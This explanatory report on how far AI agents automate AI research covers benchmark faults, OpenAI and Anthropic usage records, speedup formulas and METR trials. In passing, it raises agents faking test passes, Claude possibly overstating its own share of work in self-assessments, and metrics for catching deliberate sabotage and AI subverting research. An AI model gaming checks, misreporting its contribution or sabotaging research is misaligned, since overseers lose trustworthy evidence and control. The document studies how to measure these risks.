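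The lack of colleagues also explains many of the faulty tests. OpenAI notes that open-source bug reports and fixes often come out of long discussions, so a bug report alone may not contain what the tests require. The scikit-learn warning was one example. If a human contributor had got the wording wrong, a reviewer would have told them and they would have changed one line.

### What an unrealistic test can still show

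A test that is much easier than research can still be informative when an agent fails it. In 2024, agents entered in old Kaggle competitions kept running out of memory on a single machine, which was enough to show that they weren't ready to run a cluster. An easy test is also cheap enough to repeat with every new model.

This reasoning fails if the test itself is faulty, because agents may then fail tasks they are able to do. Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions for a group of 27 tasks, including 18 that no agent they tried had solved. After the corrections, all the frontier systems solved 15. Real work can also be easier than a test in some ways, since an agent at work can ask a question or try again after a review.

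Success on an easy test is weaker evidence, but it can still be useful. Dan and colleagues argue that their nearly solved benchmark remains good for comparing cheaper models and the costs of systems that all get the right answer. A sudden failure on a task that every recent system solves is also a sign that something has gone wrong with a product.

Private tests, such as OpenAI's 41 research bugs, reduce the risk of leaks. Jain also prefers tests built from non-public code because agents can then use the web as they would at work. The drawback is that only OpenAI's staff could discover the unsolvable problems in its earlier private test. Outside researchers found many of SWE-bench Pro's faults because its tasks were public.

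A new test can be open to inspection and still be unfamiliar to the models, but it doesn't stay unfamiliar for long, as Epoch AI found when newer models overtook its InnovationEval study.

### A checklist, applied to SWE-bench Pro V2

The researchers' advice and the problems with SWE-bench suggest seven questions to ask about any test of research engineering. SWE-bench Pro V2 is a good example because Dan and colleagues describe its construction in detail. Its scoring is very fair, but its tasks bear little resemblance to research.

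| Question | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|
| Do correct solutions pass and wrong ones fail? | Mostly. Engineers reviewed every flagged task, and at least one frontier system solves each of the 642 |
| Could an agent look up the answer or fake a pass? | Much harder than before. Agents can reach only the model itself, and the final tests run on a clean copy |
| Could a model remember the answer from training? | Yes. The projects and their repairs are older than the models |
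| Do the tasks vary in difficulty and type? | Partly. They come from 11 projects, but only a set of 51 hard tasks still separates many of the systems, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0% |
| Are the requests as vague as real ones? | No. Many of the repairs made the instructions more complete |
| Would the people who own the code accept the result? | Unknown. Maintainers haven't reviewed the solutions |
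| Does it cover the work that fills researchers' time? | Barely. Each task has a 50-minute limit, and none involves watching a training run or building a dataset |

Opus 5's score of 99.4% is therefore strong evidence that an agent can make a clearly specified change to an existing program. Such changes are a large part of prototype engineering for a researcher who can write the specification. The score is much weaker evidence that an agent can debug a training run, where the researcher often doesn't know what needs to change.

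## What do AI companies' own records show agents doing?

Researchers at AI companies give agents tasks from their own work, describe them in their own words, and have to deal with the results. OpenAI described what its agents do in two reports, published in September and November 2026, and Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude leads. Google DeepMind appears to have published nothing comparable, although in 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected AI to be able to do a researcher's job within a few years.

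These records cover real research rather than tests, but the companies choose which figures to publish, produce many of them with their own AI, and sell the agents they describe.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than people's total working time.

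Running time measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how much the agents complete. Four agents that each spend six hours failing to fix a bug add three agent-workdays to the total, while one that fixes it in 20 minutes adds a twenty-fourth of one. The figure of 3.1 therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's research staff has effectively quadrupled.

Individual use also varied widely around the average. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the running time. "Researcher" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

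Use kept rising. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the November report valued the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day, and 90th-percentile use at $23,000. OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase may come from a shift to more expensive models and changes in how models and scaffolds behave. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the average running time in October as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

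### What the agents work on

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and measured each category in tokens. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

Counting tokens makes planning look like a small share of the work, whether a person or an agent does it. Hugging Face's decision to keep 10% code in SmolLM3's training data fits in a sentence, but the scripts and tests behind it took far more text. An agent could therefore make many such decisions while adding few tokens to the planning category.

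OpenAI's description of how it works is better evidence on this point. People there still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. According to The Rundown AI, staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may therefore be starting to contribute ideas in ways that counting planning tokens doesn't measure.

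OpenAI also has indirect evidence from its support channels. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Fewer questions don't prove that researchers got good answers, but researchers have little reason to stop asking colleagues if the agents' advice leaves their experiments broken.

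### How OpenAI judges success

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify how researchers' tasks turned out. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time each would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose across the groups. But agents still needed a lot of steering, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

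OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the measured success rate considerably. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 40/70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if they all failed, to 70%, if they all succeeded.

The remaining tasks are also unlikely to be typical of research. Records clearly show whether a script ran or crashed, but often not whether a baseline was well chosen or an odd result was interpreted correctly. The success rates therefore probably reflect engineering more than planning or analysis.

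OpenAI's November report counted only successes without human intervention. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures and September's shouldn't be treated as one continuous trend, because OpenAI updated its method between the two reports. September's success rates included tasks in which a person had stepped in. For example, if agents succeeded on 60% of long tasks with help allowed, and half of those successes needed help, the rate without intervention would be 30%. Plotting the 60% and then the 30% would make agents appear to be getting worse when only the definition had changed.

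### Better agents or better delegation?

Even within the November report, the increase doesn't measure how much the models improved. OpenAI itself warns that researchers choose what to delegate and may have learned which tasks agents do well.

Its figures for different kinds of work show how large the effect could be. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users). If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a tenth of the total to two-fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any change in the agents.

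The success rate can also understate progress, because researchers may trust better agents with harder tasks of the same length. On OpenAI's fixed set of 41 research bugs, the score rose from about 50% for GPT-5.5 in April to 78% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Some of the increase in daily work therefore probably comes from better models, but we can't tell from the records how much.

METR estimated in November that models such as Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, yet in the October figures, agents completed fewer than half of the few-hour tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them without help. Differences in test conditions probably explain much of this gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria, and nobody is present to interrupt. A researcher at work may step in to save ten minutes or because the goal has changed, and a task the agent would probably have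 finished alone could then count as assisted. Some of OpenAI's sessions may also have used smaller or older models.

An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks can still save time. If failed tasks have to be redone from scratch, it saves time on average on a three-hour task as long as instructing it and checking its work take less than about 83 minutes. In practice the limit is higher, because a task that needed one correction rarely has to be redone entirely.

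How good 79% is for monitoring depends on what counts as a success. If nine runs in ten have no problem, an agent that always reports no problem will be right 90% of the time. SmolLM3's run looked healthy for two days despite a serious fault, and an agent would have helped the team most by noticing it.

### The research intern and the target for 2028

In September, OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an automated "research intern" by that month. By this it means a system that people can direct to do "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

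The definition doesn't include a success rate, so an agent could meet it while failing most of the time. The success figures OpenAI discusses are compatible with the claim but don't establish it, because they stop at tasks of four to eight hours, which is shorter than "a few days".

Still, the intern is close to the agent that Owen's two most optimistic participants expected by August 2029, one that builds and runs an experiment from a description. If OpenAI's agents do this dependably, that forecast came true about three years early. Judging by how often people intervened, the agents did it only some of the time in the summer of 2026.

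### Finding the cause of a slowdown and fixing it

In November, OpenAI published another record, about a system named the Performance Factory. When ChatGPT becomes slower after a software change, Codex agents investigate the cause. This is product maintenance rather than research, but the bugs are real, and the record covers diagnosis and repair separately.

Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agents tracked more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months and found the root cause in over 600, or about a third. Around 400 of these cases led to a proposed fix. Engineers eventually released about 50 fixes that matched or drew on the agents' suggestions, and in about 15 cases they released exactly the code Codex had written.

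Fewer than 4% of the proposed fixes therefore shipped unchanged. The rest weren't necessarily wrong. Engineers may have preferred another solution, reversed the change that caused the slowdown or decided the slowdown was too small to matter. But the pattern is the reverse of that in the SmolLM3 project, where the diagnosis was the hard part and the repair took a few lines. A change to a product that hundreds of millions of people use has to satisfy the people responsible for it. Similarly, METR's reviewers of open-source code rejected many repairs that had passed every test.

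The optimist in Owen's study who wanted partial help with debugging would probably consider the Performance Factory a success, because once the agent has identified the cause of a problem, the engineer has less left to do, even after throwing away the agent's code.

### Anthropic's index

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is the company's main measure, and it covers all of its AI research and development, including work that nobody delegates. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it alongside measures of how well people oversee Anthropic's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported the 26% figure in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

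Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. This is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which is one step below full autonomy. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

The index weights each task by the human working time it takes. If debugging takes 30 of every 100 hours, the index rises by 30 points when Claude leads debugging and by one point when Claude leads a task that takes one of those hours.

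The index counts a task only if Claude leads it, so the index can rise faster than Claude's share of the work. A task in which Claude did large chunks under close direction in February added nothing to the index. If Claude did most of the same task in August, the task added its full weight, even though Claude's share of the work may have grown much less.

Another weakness is that the index relies partly on Claude's own judgements of how much Claude did. If Claude overestimates its part in a project, the figure will be too high. OpenAI's success rates have a similar problem, because an AI agent classified the results. Both companies could reduce this problem by having people rate a random sample and publishing how often their ratings agree with the AI's. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, and their job would include monitoring these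 measures.

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. If agents in one laboratory are given 10% of the work and succeed on 90% of it, they complete 9% of all the work. If agents in another are given 60% and succeed on 45% of it, they complete 27%. The second laboratory is much more automated despite its lower success rate. Anthropic's index is designed to capture that difference, but outsiders can't tell from it which tasks make up the 26%.

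Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware show that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same kind of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day as before, although the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware notes that the figures are unaudited and came out days after Anthropic filed to go public.

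### Have the models crossed the companies' own thresholds?

Both companies have set thresholds at which AI's role in AI research would call for stronger precautions. OpenAI's threshold is a model equal to a capable mid-career research engineer. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored below the level on the 41 research bugs that would indicate such a model. This doesn't contradict that month's announcement, because an intern is by definition less capable than a mid-career engineer.

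Anthropic's threshold depends on the pace of progress rather than on what a model can do in a test. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the company's policy of July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
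2. The cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other resources.

Anthropic's case for being below its threshold has become weaker over the year. Its February report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its size, its wording and people's known difficulty in estimating how much AI speeds them up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a similar doubt about a later claim from Anthropic's staff. It argues that AI was very unlikely to have been as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

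In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because the models did so well on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer registered improvements.

The public version expressed more certainty than the private one. In the version METR was allowed to read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the report implied a factor of 1.97. With an estimate this close to the limit, a small change in method could put Anthropic above it.

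Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. That estimate doesn't rule out a factor of two.

In November, METR, an outside reviewer, went further than Anthropic had. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic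 redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster.

### The records beside the ratings of 2024

Owen's 2024 ratings covered eight research tasks. The companies' records bear on most of them, though seldom with a success rate.

| Task | 2024 rating | What the records show by late 2026 | How the rating has held up |
|---|---|---|---|
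| High-level planning | Harder | Minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI, where people set the priorities | Well so far |
| Detailed planning | Unclear | No separate figure | Can't tell |
| Prototype engineering | Easier | Research and infrastructure code was the largest use in January and has grown since; Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code | Well |
| Performance engineering | Unclear | Training code 52 times faster in Anthropic's test; 25% success on inference and serving code at OpenAI | Still mixed |
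| Debugging | Easier | Fewer requests for help; causes found for about a third of ChatGPT slowdowns, but few of the agents' own fixes used | Well for diagnosis, less so for repair |
| Organising distributed training | Unclear | Staff say agents are good at troubleshooting infrastructure; no success rate | Can't tell |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | 79% success without intervention at OpenAI | Well |
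| Analysing results | Harder | Staff criticise agents' research judgement; no success rate | Probably well |

The forecast was mostly right about the order in which tasks would be automated. Agents now do a good deal of all three tasks that Owen rated easier, and people still make the decisions that participants expected to keep. The mixed opinions on performance engineering were also justified. An agent that only has to make a program faster gets a clear score after every attempt, but serving code also has to work with the rest of a product, and only some of it is performance work.

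The participants were less accurate about how far automation would go. Half of them expected little more than better assistants. Two years later, agents at OpenAI ran for several times as long as people worked, and completed some several-hour tasks on their own. Three participants had worried that agents would take too much computing power away from experiments, but OpenAI's researchers use them on this scale anyway. However, six of the eight had expected no significant task to become fully automated by 2029, and even at 79%, people still have to deal with about one monitoring task in five.

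The interviews also omitted the work of keeping a released model available to the public. This work matters a great deal to companies, and agents do badly at writing the code for it. Anyone who relied only on the 2024 list would overestimate the share of a company's engineering that agents could take over.

Neither company reports how often agents plan a useful comparison or correctly interpret its result, the tasks where agents failed in the tests of whole projects. The figures also come from two very rich companies using their own models. At October's list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use would cost a university group about $50,000 per person over 21 working days.

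## How much does automated engineering speed up research?

An agent that halves debugging time shortens a project by less than half, because the researcher still has to plan the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The overall speedup depends on how much of the project the agent affects.

### The limit set by the remaining work

Suppose a share f of a project's time goes on tasks that AI makes s times as fast, and the rest stays the same. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged work still takes 1 − f and the faster work now takes f/s. The whole project therefore goes

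1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

If a ten-week project includes six weeks of engineering (f = 0.6) and AI makes the engineering three times as fast, those six weeks become two. The project then takes six weeks instead of ten, which is 1.67 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, the other four weeks would remain, so the project could go at most 2.5 times as fast.

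| Share of time affected | 1.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.43 | 2.5 | 5.26 | 10 |

Making 90% of the work three times as fast saves as much time as making 60% of it instantaneous. So once AI is fast at some tasks, extending it to new ones helps more than making it even faster at the old ones.

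The highest estimate in Owen's interviews was that an agent could automate 60% of one participant's time, which implies a maximum speedup of 2.5 times. Another participant expected to save only "hours or days". Saving three days out of 60 would be a speedup of 1.05 times.

One pessimistic participant's ceiling of 20 to 50% for a copilot is compatible with the 60% figure. If engineering takes 60% of the time, an assistant that makes it 1.5 times as fast raises the overall pace by 25%, and one that makes it twice as fast raises the pace by 43%. The participant may have expected the engineering speedup, s, to stay low while a person still does the work. Even an agent that works alone has a limited s, because somebody has to instruct it and check the result. If that takes a quarter of the time the task used to take, s can't exceed 4.

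By the same formula, if the 26% of research work that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026 had taken people no time, the speedup would have been 1.35, well short of the company's central estimate of just below two. For both the 26% and the central estimate to be right, Claude must also have made the other 74% of the work almost 1.5 times as fast, or the company must have gained in ways the formula leaves out.

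### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a project's tasks are done one after another, but an agent can work while the researcher does something else. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of people using OpenAI's Codex ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. If a job takes six hours whether a researcher or an agent does it, and the agent needs only one hour of the researcher's attention, using the agent doesn't finish the job sooner, but it gives the researcher five hours for other work.

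The answer therefore depends on whether f is a share of calendar time or of a person's working time. Consider an experiment with three days of coding and seven days of training. Instant coding shortens it from ten days to seven, a speedup of 1.43. But it also cuts the researcher's own work from three days to almost nothing, so they could start several more experiments during the week of training if they had the chips.

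Faster engineering also makes more experiments worthwhile. Few people would spend two days coding a check that has a one-in-ten chance of finding a problem, but many would if it took ten minutes. The formula compares the same project with and without AI, so it leaves out the benefit of checks that nobody would have run without AI.

AI can also look more useful than it is when it changes which tasks researchers do. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. Suppose a researcher used to spend ten hours coding an experiment. With AI, the coding takes five hours, and the researcher spends the other five on a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. This work would have taken 50 hours without AI, so the researcher seems to be five times as fast. But if the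 dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of the old work, the researcher has produced 1.2 times as much value in the same ten hours.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Economists have a more general version of the same calculation. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that people or machines can perform, and asks how much progress a fixed budget buys. The answer depends on three quantities:

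- γ, the share of tasks that AI performs.
- C, its cost advantage, or how much more of those tasks a dollar buys from AI than from people.
- θ, a negative number that sets how strongly the tasks depend on one another. The further it is below zero, the stronger the bottlenecks.

Compared with research done entirely by people, Jones's equation for the rate of progress works out to a speedup of

(γ × C^(−e) + 1 − γ)^(−1/e), where e = θ/(θ − 1).

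As θ falls towards minus infinity, e approaches 1 and the equation turns into the earlier formula, with money in place of time. Amdahl's law is therefore the case with the strongest possible bottlenecks, where extra output on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. Weaker bottlenecks give larger gains, as these results for γ = 0.6 show:

| Bottlenecks | C = 3 | C = 10 | Unlimited C |
|---|---|---|---|
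| Strongest (θ → −∞) | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| Intermediate (θ = −1) | 1.79 | 2.88 | 6.25 |
| Weakest in the model (θ → 0) | 1.93 | 3.98 | No limit |

The strength of the bottlenecks hardly matters if AI has only a modest advantage over people, but it matters enormously if AI becomes much better. People who agree about what today's agents can do may therefore still disagree about where automation will lead. In research, the question is whether many cheap experiments can make up for less careful planning. They might when a researcher is tuning a learning rate, since trying more values makes up for a poor first guess, but they are less likely to help when every experiment uses the same unfair baseline.

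Jones also shows that a small improvement in AI at the tasks it already does raises the rate of progress in proportion to machines' share of research spending. With γ = 0.6 and θ = −1, that share is 46% when C is 3, so AI that is 10% better speeds up progress by about 4.6%. When C is 100, most of the budget goes to the people doing the remaining 40% of the tasks. Machines' share falls to 13%, and the same improvement adds only 1.3%.

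OpenAI's description of its own research is closer to the case of strong bottlenecks. A new method must be designed, evaluated, tested at scale and debugged before it reaches a main training run, and a failure at any stage can delay the whole process. The company expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. In the ten-week project, the work that AI did not automate, including planning, took 40% of the time before AI and two-thirds afterwards.

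### Computing power

A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. Researchers who can code ten experiments a day will gain little if they have chips for only two. Three of Owen's participants also worried about the computing power that agents themselves use.

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers seem to have had more experiments to run than their computing power allowed. On 7 August, the company restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. OpenAI says its researchers reported finding other uses for the computing power.

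Better engineering can reduce the computing an experiment needs. If an agent makes a training program twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Finding faults early also saves computing. For example, catching SmolLM3's seed error in a small test would have avoided restarting the main run.

A shortage of chips therefore limits the benefit of using agents to write more experiments, but makes their work on performance engineering and early debugging more valuable.

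### Researchers' knowledge of their own code

Two of Owen's participants said that researchers must know their own code to interpret its results. If so, automating the engineering could slow down the remaining planning and analysis. Suppose engineering in the ten-week project becomes three times as fast, but the other four weeks of work take 25% longer because the researcher no longer knows the code. The project then takes seven weeks, compared with six without that slowdown, and the speedup falls from 1.67 to 1.43. If the remaining work took twice as long, the project would still take ten weeks and automation would save no time.

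Many senior researchers already work without writing the code themselves. A participant told Owen that people in AI who don't do the engineering are almost always managing those who do. These managers still interpret results and choose new directions, so writing every line yourself can't be essential. But they can question the person who wrote the code, and most of them wrote plenty of their own earlier in their careers.

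Reading an agent's code is also faster than writing the code oneself. If writing takes ten hours and understanding the agent's version takes four, the researcher can keep the knowledge and still work 2.5 times as fast on that part. The objection is strongest for unfamiliar research, where a researcher may learn what matters only by making the decisions an agent would now make.

### Two randomised trials

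Calculations like these need real values for s. In a randomised trial, METR measured the effect of AI tools available from February to June 2025. According to the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When developers could use it, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

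Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) still stands by that result for the tools of early 2025. The developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, so they must have believed it was cutting their time by roughly a fifth.

The sample was small, at sixteen developers, and they had only moderate experience with AI tools. They also knew their projects very well, so an assistant had less to add than it might for someone working in unfamiliar code or writing a new experiment from scratch. The models were much weaker than today's agents, so the trial provides little evidence of how fast people work now. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because many later estimates of productivity rely on people's own reports.

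METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. They completed more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, and METR again chose at random whether they could use AI. The estimates now pointed towards a speedup:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
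| Newly recruited developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A developer who takes 18% less time works about 1.22 times as fast. However, both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the real effect because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

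The measured benefit can be much too low if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others. The average saving across all ten is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the five that AI would help with, the average saving on the remaining seven is 14%.

Another problem was that some developers didn't finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Some also did more careful work in one condition than in the other. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

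METR thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. To see how much the missing data might matter, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect and estimated a speedup of about 20%. Its author says this isn't a best guess, but it suggests that selection would have had to be very strong to hide a doubling of speed for these developers and tools.

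Neither trial tested machine-learning research. Open-source maintenance resembles prototype engineering and debugging in some ways, but it involves no waiting for training runs and seldom produces ambiguous results.

METR's possible solutions involve trade-offs. It could choose the tasks itself, but would then lose the realism of letting developers work on their own projects. It could also assign each person to use AI for all their tasks or none. That would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

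### What technical workers report

METR's survey of February to April 2026 is more recent and covers more kinds of work. It had 349 respondents, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

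METR had expected this gap, for the reason the dashboard example illustrates. One of the value questions asked how long the previous month's work, or something equally valuable, would have taken without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to replace them. Value is harder to estimate than speed, but it is closer to what matters for the pace of research.

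Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. These figures may well be too high. Seven respondents gave an increase of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the study, perhaps because they knew about the misjudgements in the first trial. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of people invited by email responded.

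### Experiments per researcher, and what staff would give up

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Codex use increased as well, but OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over the same period. If each researcher has twice as many chips and runs twice as many experiments, Codex may have contributed nothing to the increase. The number of experiments per chip would be more informative, though it could also rise because researchers were running smaller tests.

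Output counts are even harder to interpret. Johnston and colleagues report that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that doesn't mean researchers there did 50 times as much research.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount, EconoTimes reports. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, 60% of the staff with agents would produce as much as the full team without them, which implies a speedup of 1.67 times. The same reasoning for computing power gives 1.43 times.

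Output can't be proportional to both staff and chips, however, because doubling both would then quadruple it. A common economic assumption is that doubling both doubles output, with each input contributing a fixed percentage of the effect. If one researcher gave both median answers, losing 40% of the staff must reduce the team's output as much as losing 30% of its chips. Under the economic assumption, either loss would reduce output by about 19%, so the agents would be making the team only about 1.23 times as productive. The same answers can therefore imply quite different speedups, depending on what limits the research.

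The question was also hypothetical, so no team had to give up colleagues or chips. Still, a researcher who says they would trade two-fifths of their team for agents probably finds them more than just convenient.

### Measuring productivity instead of testing agents

Five of Owen's eight participants would have preferred to measure how much AI tools helped people rather than test agents on their own. A test of an agent working alone can miss the value of partial help, which might save researchers hours every week even if every agent failed the test.

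Their preferences mostly followed their forecasts. The two people who expected extensive automation wanted tests of agents, and the two pessimists argued most strongly for measuring productivity. Owen concluded that it might be best to do both, using agent tests to detect rapid automation.

METR's second trial has since revealed a weakness in the approach the five preferred. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, so the larger the effect, the harder it is to compare work with and without AI. Trials also become more expensive, because tasks done without AI take longer.

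In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They expect no single metric to be enough.

| Source of data | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI alone, people alone and people with AI; tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly reductions in the computing needed for a given level of performance |
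| Surveys | Staff's use of AI and their estimated gains; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work and when people find them; incidents in which AI subverts the research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions that AI may take without approval |

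About half of these concern oversight rather than speed. The most useful one for the speedup formula is the record of how researchers spend their time, which would replace guesses about f with measurements. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. They rate this as moderately feasible, with privacy as one of the main difficulties, and note that it would miss time spent thinking about a problem on the way home. OpenAI's November report has a section on how its researchers spend their time.

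Comparing AI alone, people alone and people with AI on the same tasks would help measure s and show whether people still add anything. If a person with an agent does no better than the agent alone, the person's time on that task is no longer useful, at least under the conditions of the test.

The reduction in computing needed for a given performance measures progress more directly. If a model can reach last year's score with half of last year's computing, efficiency has doubled. This measure captures improvements however researchers made them, including through parallel work and experiments that need little computing, both of which the formula leaves out. But as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, it can't identify the cause. Better data, human ideas or larger training runs could produce the same gain, so a company would have to compare the gain with records of what its agents were doing at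 the time.
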